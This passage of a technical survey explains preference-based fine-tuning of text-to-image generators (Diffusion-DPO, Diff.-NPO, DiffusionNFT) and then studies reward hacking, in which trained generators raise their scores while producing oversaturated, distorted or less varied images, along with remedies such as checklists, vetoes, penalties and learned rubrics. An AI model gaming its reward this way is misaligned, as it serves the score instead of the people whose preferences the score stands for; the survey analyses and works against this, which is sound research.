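They also tested how much the quality of the preference model matters. They trained FLUX.2-dev with versions of Arena's reward model that had learned from different numbers of votes, each combined with the same scores for faithfulness and unrequested additions. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the results with the original generator's images:

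| Votes used to train the reward model | How often the judge preferred the trained generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

More votes helped, but most of the gain came from the first 100,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small difference between the second and third rows could be due to chance.

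### Training on preference pairs directly

The methods described so far turn people's choices into a score, then train a generator on it. Diffusion-DPO (2023) skips the separate preference model by adapting direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for language models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) outlines the derivation.

It starts from the goal of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the original generator, called the reference:

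maximise: average reward − β × KL(generator, reference)

The KL divergence here compares the two generators' distributions of images, and a larger β keeps them closer together. The ideal generator for this goal would make each image with a probability p proportional to p_ref × e^(reward/β), where p_ref is the reference's probability of making it. Solving this for the reward gives

reward = β × log(p / p_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

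So the reward can be calculated by comparing a generator that has reached this goal with the reference generator. An image has a high reward if the trained generator is more likely to make it than the reference is.

The next step is to put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two rewards matters. The last term cancels because both images in a preference pair have the same prompt. The resulting loss depends on the generator and the recorded choices, with no separate score.

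Calculating p for a whole image would mean adding up every possible path from noise to that image, which is impractical. Diffusion-DPO approximates it with denoising errors. The program adds noise to both images in a pair, and the trained generator and the reference each estimate that noise. For each image, let

δ = reference's squared error − trained generator's squared error

A positive δ means that the trained generator is now better than the reference at denoising that image. The loss is

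loss = −log σ(k × [δ of preferred image − δ of rejected image])

where σ is the logistic function from Bradley–Terry and k combines β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level.

Suppose k is 10 and the reference has an error of 0.50 on both images. Before training, both δs are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Later, the trained generator's error is 0.45 on the preferred image and 0.52 on the rejected one, so the δs are 0.05 and −0.02, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.7) = 0.40. But the loss depends only on the difference between the δs, so it would fall slightly further if the errors rose to 0.52 and 0.60, even though the generator would then be worse at both images.

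In 2023, Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL on Pick-a-Pic. People preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original model's. But a strong generator from 2026 may well make better images than either one in an old Pick-a-Pic pair, so training it to imitate the preferred image could make it worse.

Online variants of DPO address this by having the generator make new images during training. Asking people to choose between these images would be slow, so researchers usually use existing scores to choose. This means they again need a preference model, which DPO had made unnecessary, to label the images.

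### Preferences that form a circle

Diffusion-DPO also inherits an assumption from Bradley–Terry, which is that one consistent ranking explains people's choices. Suppose the users who type the shop owner's prompt fall into three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outline | Sunlit street | Studio photograph |
| 2 | Sunlit street | Studio photograph | Outline |
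| 3 | Studio photograph | Outline | Sunlit street |

Two thirds of the users prefer the outline to the street, two thirds prefer the street to the photograph, and two thirds prefer the photograph to the outline. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three images the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Diff.-NPO, a method by Hu, Bai and colleagues, drops this assumption. It treats training as a game in which a generator tries to make images that people would prefer to those of its own previous version, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference. The ideal result is a Nash equilibrium, where no other generator could do better against the trained one. In the example, ignoring the penalty, a generator that always draws the outline would lose two thirds of its comparisons with one that always makes the photograph. A generator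 that makes each kind of image a third of the time would win half of its comparisons against any opponent.

The loss resembles Diffusion-DPO's, but it compares the generator with both its previous version and the reference. A weight sets the balance between the two, from 0, where only the previous version counts, to 1, where only the reference counts and the method becomes ordinary online DPO. A weight of 0.5 worked best overall.

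For each Pick-a-Pic prompt, the generator made eight images. The researchers ranked them by PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, and averaged the five ranks. The image with the best average became the preferred one and the image with the worst became the rejected one. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the results compared with the original generators were:

| Generator | Average win rate, online DPO | Average win rate, Diff.-NPO |
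|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74.2% | 77.7% |

The experiment doesn't test the argument about circular preferences, because an average rank puts the eight images in a single order, so the training data for a prompt can't contain circular preferences. The improvement probably comes from comparing the generator with its previous version, which would help even if everybody's preferences were consistent. The win rates are averages over the same five scores used to select the training images, so they show that Diff.-NPO raises those scores more than online DPO does, but not that people prefer its images.

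### Methods used on current generators

The clearest results on recent generators come from Ban and colleagues, who applied DiffusionNFT with LoRA to two open models and entered the results in Arena's leaderboard:

| Generator | Original rating | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

The trained Ideogram 4 had a higher rating than any other open model on the leaderboard of September 4, 2026. It led the original by 20 points, which means it would win only about 53% of direct comparisons between the two. The gain may be smaller than FLUX.2-dev's because Ideogram 4 was better to begin with. These are Arena's versions of the two generators, so they don't show how Black Forest Labs and Ideogram trained the originals. The makers of HyperSDXL, a one-step generator that Eyring and colleagues tested, do report training it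 on rewards.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists the rewards that different methods have used. DDPO used the aesthetic score and also compared the prompt with a VLM's description of each image. Flow-GRPO combined PickScore with *GenEval*, and DanceGRPO, which also compares groups of images, combined HPSv2.1 with CLIP. T2I-R1 used four rewards, including HPS and an object detector. Most of these combinations pair a score for how much people like an image with one for whether it follows the prompt.

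## What goes wrong when a generator is trained on these scores?

A generator trained on a score can get higher scores while making worse pictures, which researchers call reward hacking. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) define a score as hackable if a generator that maximises it can end up worse than the original generator on the quality the score is meant to measure. Reward hacking happens because training makes high-scoring images more likely, whatever the reason for their high scores.

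### Why training finds rare errors

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures of a bicycle leaning on a red door. Of these, 999 are ordinary and one has glowing colours and a melted frame. People would dislike the melted bicycle, but it scores 2 points higher than the others. A test on 500 pictures from this generator would probably not include a melted bicycle, so the score would look accurate.

Training changes how often each picture occurs. The formula for the ideal generator, from the derivation of Diffusion-DPO, can be rewritten in terms of odds:

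odds after training = odds before training × e^(score difference / β)

As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original generator. The odds of a melted bicycle start at 1 to 999, and the score difference is 2.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of melted bicycles after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 96% |

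Real training only approximates this rule, but the rule shows how an error that would almost never appear in a benchmark can dominate a generator's output.

The score also becomes less reliable as training goes on. He and colleagues note that preference models are accurate only for images like those they learned from, and *ROCM* (2025) attributes reward hacking to generators whose output becomes too different from such images. Scores based on fixed rules have a different weakness because each checks only one thing. When He and colleagues rewarded a generator only for writing the right words on a shopfront, it made noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

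The training method can add to the problem. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that Pref-GRPO's developers blame dividing by a group's standard deviation, which exaggerates small differences. Their method compares images in pairs instead.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer another explanation. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score varied a lot between prompts. They argue that methods go wrong by minimising a constant minus the score, with the same constant for every prompt. But the constant can't cause the harm by itself, because it doesn't affect the direction of training. Their more convincing point is that nothing stops training from pushing the score past what the best image for a prompt deserves. Once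 a generator makes the best possible picture of a plain red door, it can raise the score further only by exploiting the scorer's errors.

### One score rises and others fall

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, rather than by removing noise. They used four rewards in separate runs and tracked eight scores over about 3,000 steps.

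| Reward | Effect on scores | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and the aesthetic score rose, and measures of prompt faithfulness fell | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours |
| An object detector | The detector's score rose, and HPS and measures of image quality fell | Simple scenes centred on objects |
| A VLM fine-tuned to judge prompt faithfulness | The VLM's score rose, and HPS and measures of image quality fell | Simple scenes centred on objects |
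| HPS and the detector | Both rose moderately | Still oversaturated |

The run trained on HPS alone broke down soon after 1,200 steps, when even its HPS score began to collapse. None of the rewards consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward, a broader VLM-based score.

Images sometimes improved as their scores rose. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate images for WISE, a benchmark of world knowledge. After training on HPS, the small version of Janus-Pro improved from 0.36 to 0.45 in realism and from 0.24 to 0.30 in consistency with the prompt. The larger version got worse, falling from 0.55 to 0.47 in realism and from 0.43 to 0.42 in consistency. Perhaps even a flawed score helps a weak generator at first because it has so much to learn, while the score's errors start to harm a stronger one sooner.

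### Distorted objects

Generators trained on each of the four rewards produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scores detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, but only one had visible distortions. If a score rated both images equally, that counted as half a correct answer.

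| Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArtifactReward, the team's own score | 80% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| VLM fine-tuned to judge prompt faithfulness | 56% |
| HPS | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 42% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so HPS did no better than guessing. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because it still detects a bicycle when the bicycle looks melted. ImageReward's better result may come from its raters, who had to check for such faults.

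ArtifactReward asks a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts:

score = probability of "no" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

Hong and colleagues used a program and about 200 labelled images to improve the question, without retraining the VLM. In each round, the program reviewed the VLM's mistakes, proposed new wordings, and kept those that best separated the two kinds of image. One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The team chose both the test pairs and the images used to tune the question, which probably gave ArtifactReward an advantage over the other scores.

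Adding ArtifactReward to the training raised the realism ratings that GPT-4o gave to images from both sizes of Janus-Pro, in every combination tested. For the larger version trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, above its level before any of this training. Its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58 because the colours were less exaggerated. GPT-4o is a VLM, so its ratings are weaker evidence than human comparisons would be.

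### Each score encourages its own habits

*NormGuard* (2026) lists excessive sharpening, biased colours and unnatural lighting as typical results of optimising PickScore or HPS. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator trained for 780 steps on a new preference model drifted towards animation and added people that the prompts did not mention. *AutoRubric-T2I* shows a similar addition after 500 steps of training on HPSv3. The prompt described only a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, but the image also contained a person, and HPSv3 still gave it a high score.

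Ban and colleagues saw a drift in the opposite direction, towards photographs. When asked for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, their trained generator produced something close to a photograph. It also put meaningless letters on a napkin when the prompt mentioned no text. Because the faults differ between scores, a developer can't rely on one list of them and may have to look at the trained generator's images to find out what it has learned.

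### Fewer different images

Training on a score also makes the images for a prompt more alike, and would do so even if the score had no errors. Suppose a sunlit street has a PickScore of 21.2 and a bare outline has 21.0, and the original generator makes them equally often. PickScore's formula predicts that people would choose the street about 55% of the time. By the rule for odds, a generator trained with β = 0.1 would make the street 88% of the time, and one trained with β = 0.02 would almost never make the outline. As β approaches zero, the ideal generator makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt.

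*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. Its measures of variety were DreamSim, which estimates how different two images look, and the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains.

| Generator | PickScore, rescaled to 0–1 | Average difference (DreamSim) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
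| Before training | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
| With a penalty for moving away from the original | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| With DRIFT, the team's method | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

Training halved the Vendi score, and the penalty hardly helped. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty acts only on images the generator still makes. Once the generator stops drawing outlines, none appear in training, so nothing leads it to draw them again.

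DRIFT trains on a group of similar images for each prompt, leaving out the outliers. It also adds random noise to the prompt's vectors and rewards images for differing from the others in their group. This reward is capped because a generator could otherwise earn it with noisy, low-quality pictures. DRIFT recovered only about a fifth of the lost Vendi score. Its DreamSim result looks better, but is weaker evidence because DRIFT uses DreamSim in training.

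This loss matters most to users who want something unusual. Before training, the shop owner could have found an outline among a hundred generated pictures, but afterwards all hundred may show the street.

### Adding checklists to a preference score

Ban and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to prevent reward hacking in a recent generator, FLUX.2-dev. They trained it on different combinations of rewards, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the resulting images with the original generator's for 1,000 prompts. The columns show the results with two preference models, Arena's and PickScore.

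| Reward | Win rate with Arena's model | Win rate with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Plus a checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Plus a checklist of unrequested additions, for every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, but with the second checklist only for strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. When generators were trained on a preference model alone, the score kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. The generators also followed the prompt less and less faithfully. In a single score, attractive lighting can make up for a missing object, and lighting is probably easier to learn.

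A generator trained only on the checklist of requested content also did badly, winning 36.6% of comparisons, because its images lost detail and scenery. Even combined with a preference model, the checklist can lead a generator to add things that make the requested content easier to recognise. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

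The second checklist penalises such additions, but it can also remove details that the user would have welcomed. When Ban and colleagues applied it to every prompt, some backgrounds turned into flat white. This is why they use the strict, neutral and open labels, which divided the 10,000 training prompts as follows:

| Label | Prompts | Example | Additions that count against the image |
|---|---|---|---|
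| Strict | 3,140 | A pixel-art spaceship seen from above, with no background | Anything prominent that the prompt doesn't request |
| Neutral | 4,443 | Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with three named sights | None |
| Open | 2,405 | A cat in red moccasins | None |

This is called intent gating, though the language model's label depends only on the prompt. The shop owner's "a bicycle leaning on a red door" is as short as the prompt about the cat, so the model would probably label it open. The generator would then get no penalty for adding the cobbled street and the flowers, although she wanted neither.

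### Vetoes and averaged generators

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failed images from their best generator and found the two problems mentioned above, meaningless writing and the drift towards photographs. They had a VLM check for both during training. The VLM can recognise meaningless writing in a single image, but it is harder to judge how photographic a drawing may look, so for that check the VLM compares the image with one from the original generator. It makes this comparison only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

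If the VLM finds either fault, the program removes any advantage the image had from the preference model:

new preference score = old score − max(old score, 0)

The scores here are relative to the batch's average. A faulty image loses any positive score, so 1.2 drops to 0 but −0.4 stays at −0.4. Images without the fault keep their scores. Ban and colleagues call this a one-sided veto. They also tried giving a bonus to images that passed the checks, but this gave the generator another score to exploit and lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 52.6% with Arena's model and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

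The veto changed which prompts the generator failed on but didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without it. The version without the veto clearly lost on 204 prompts and the version with it on 234, with only 92 prompts in common. Averaging the changes that training had made to the two generators' weights gave a third generator, which won 66.0% of comparisons with Arena's model and 62.6% with PickScore. Averaging two stages of a single training run helped less, so the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards.

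Arena's reward model also improved with more training votes, but the checklists were still necessary. Without them, the version trained on all the votes reached only 50.7%.

Preference training alone did much more harm to Ideogram 4, a stronger generator. Its win rate was 26.6% with Arena's model and 33.4% with PickScore, even though Ban and colleagues had added a reward for correct spelling to protect its ability to write text. With both checklists, the win rates rose to 55.3% and 53.7%.

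### How far to trust these results

Most of these figures come from a VLM judge. Ban and colleagues also saved five versions during each run and reported the one that judge scored highest on the same 1,000 prompts, which slightly inflates the results. They trained with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The checklists also helped when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but the figures were different. With the gated checklist, they were 56.1% for Arena's model and 61.1% for PickScore, so the two judges rank the preference models differently.

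The best evidence is the 69-point Elo gain on Arena's leaderboard, because it comes from people's votes. It implies a win rate of about 60%, somewhat lower than the judge's 66%.

Ban and colleagues all work for Arena, which operates the leaderboard and supplied the votes and prompts for training. The company has an interest in showing that its data are valuable, and a generator trained on the choices of Arena's visitors should do especially well with those visitors. The results with PickScore are reassuring because PickScore is public. The team reached 61.5% using PickScore and 1,000 of their training prompts, which they plan to release, so others should be able to test the method.

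### What other remedies assume

Ban and colleagues' method depends on people or VLMs recognising faults and describing them as questions. Other remedies rest on different assumptions.

| Remedy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Staying close to the original generator | The original is already good, and the score's worst errors involve images it rarely makes |
| Stopping early | Some other measure shows when quality begins to fall |
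| Mixing scores | The scores have different faults |
| Pareto-based balancing | The scores are reliable, and a sample of images shows how high each prompt can score |
| Learned rubrics | Written rules can describe what people want, and a VLM can apply them |

The penalty for moving away from the original generator can lower the final score only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average PickScore from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. Choosing the penalty's strength, β, is difficult. *DeRaDiff* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion XL went from mild to severe reward hacking as β fell from 750 to 250, on a different scale from the β in the bicycle example. Its method changes the effective strength while the generator is making images, so developers can correct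 a bad choice without retraining.

He and colleagues object that the penalty also holds back real improvements, since it discourages anything the original generator rarely made. Their method applies it to only about 10% of the images, those that the training score rates much higher than two other scores do:

suspicion = share of the batch the image beats on the training score − average share it beats on the other two

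If an image beats 95% of the batch on PickScore but only 40% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, the gap between PickScore and the average of the other two is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and the image would probably receive the penalty. This works only if the other scores don't make the same mistake. The aesthetic score, for example, did worse than guessing on Hong and colleagues' distorted objects.

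Another option is to keep the generator close to real images rather than to its original version. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one such method, DDRL, which its developers tested using more than a million hours of processor time and 10,000 human evaluations. With this approach, the result depends on which real images the developers choose.

Penalties and similar limits may only delay reward hacking, as they did in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. This makes it hard to compare methods after a fixed number of training steps, because a method that merely learns more slowly would look safer. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore compares generators that have reached the same score, using 64 images per prompt to measure how far each has drifted and how varied its images are.

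Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but the score being optimised can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Ban and colleagues used a form of early stopping, choosing among five saved versions with a VLM as a separate measure. This wasn't enough when training used a preference model alone, because with PickScore even the first saved version, after 30 updates, was worse than the original generator.

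### Mixing and balancing scores

Mixing scores helps when one score penalises the images that another overrates. HPS and the object detector partly did this for Hong and colleagues, but neither penalises distorted objects, so the distortions remained. Using more scores doesn't guarantee a better result. Ban and colleagues also tested a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with *GenEval* and a spelling test added at some stages. After this training, FLUX.2-dev won only 29.0% of comparisons with its original version, a smaller share than after training on PickScore alone.

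The scores can also conflict. When Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.3% while its HPS fell by 2.8%. Developers who train on a weighted sum of the scores have to decide how much each one counts, and the best weights may differ between prompts.

Ba and colleagues avoid fixed weights by using Pareto dominance. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose three images have these scores:

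| Image | Faithfulness | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other. A and C therefore form the Pareto frontier, the set of images that no other image dominates. Before training, the program makes 50 images for each prompt and finds their frontier. Training then moves the scores of dominated images towards the frontier, using optimal transport to find the smallest overall change. These targets are achievable because the generator has already reached them for that prompt. Later in training, the frontier can move as the generator makes better images.

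At fixed intervals, GPT-4o also checks the images for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the program drops the score responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In a test on 200 cases, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. The program dropped CLIP and HPS and kept ICT and HP, two scores the same team introduced in 2025.

The researchers counted how often an image beat the original generator's image on all four scores at once. This happened for 17.1% of images with their method and 12.7% with an equal mix of the four scores. Large gains on a few images or on one score can raise an average, but they raise this count less easily. Ten annotators also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's images to the original generator's 76.3% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61.3% of the time. Much of the improvement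 may therefore come from HP rather than the balancing.

### Learned rubrics

*AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the preference model with a list of written rules, learned from only 256 preference pairs:

1. A VLM explains why the preferred image in each pair won, and turns the explanations into general rules.
2. A second VLM estimates the probability that each image satisfies each rule.
3. Logistic regression finds weights for the rules, as in *VisionReward*. A penalty on the total weight reduces the weights of redundant rules to zero, and the program keeps at most 20 rules.
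4. The first VLM examines 16 pairs that the rules got wrong and writes new ones. The process runs for ten rounds.

An image's reward is the weighted sum of the probabilities. All the weights are positive, so satisfying a rule never lowers the reward, and a developer can read the rules to see what the generator is learning.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 and on rules learned from HPSv3's data, then tested it on short prompts from two benchmarks of prompt faithfulness:

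| Generator | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.3% | 61.0% |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 68.8% | 58.8% |
| Trained on the rules | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The rules did better on both benchmarks, while HPSv3 made the generator worse on one of them. Thirty annotators also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from the generator trained on the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The researchers give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is too small because they treated all 600 votes as independent even though the votes covered only 20 prompts.

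Scoring an image takes 20 VLM calls, about 20 times the computation of a preference model built on a VLM. These rules are the same for every prompt, whereas Ban and colleagues write new questions for each one. The rules' weights reflect what people in the training data usually preferred. The researchers warn that these weights may not suit highly stylised images, and suggest keeping the rules but fitting new weights to a small set of choices between images of the relevant kind. For example, a company that makes stencils could use a few hundred choices between stencils.
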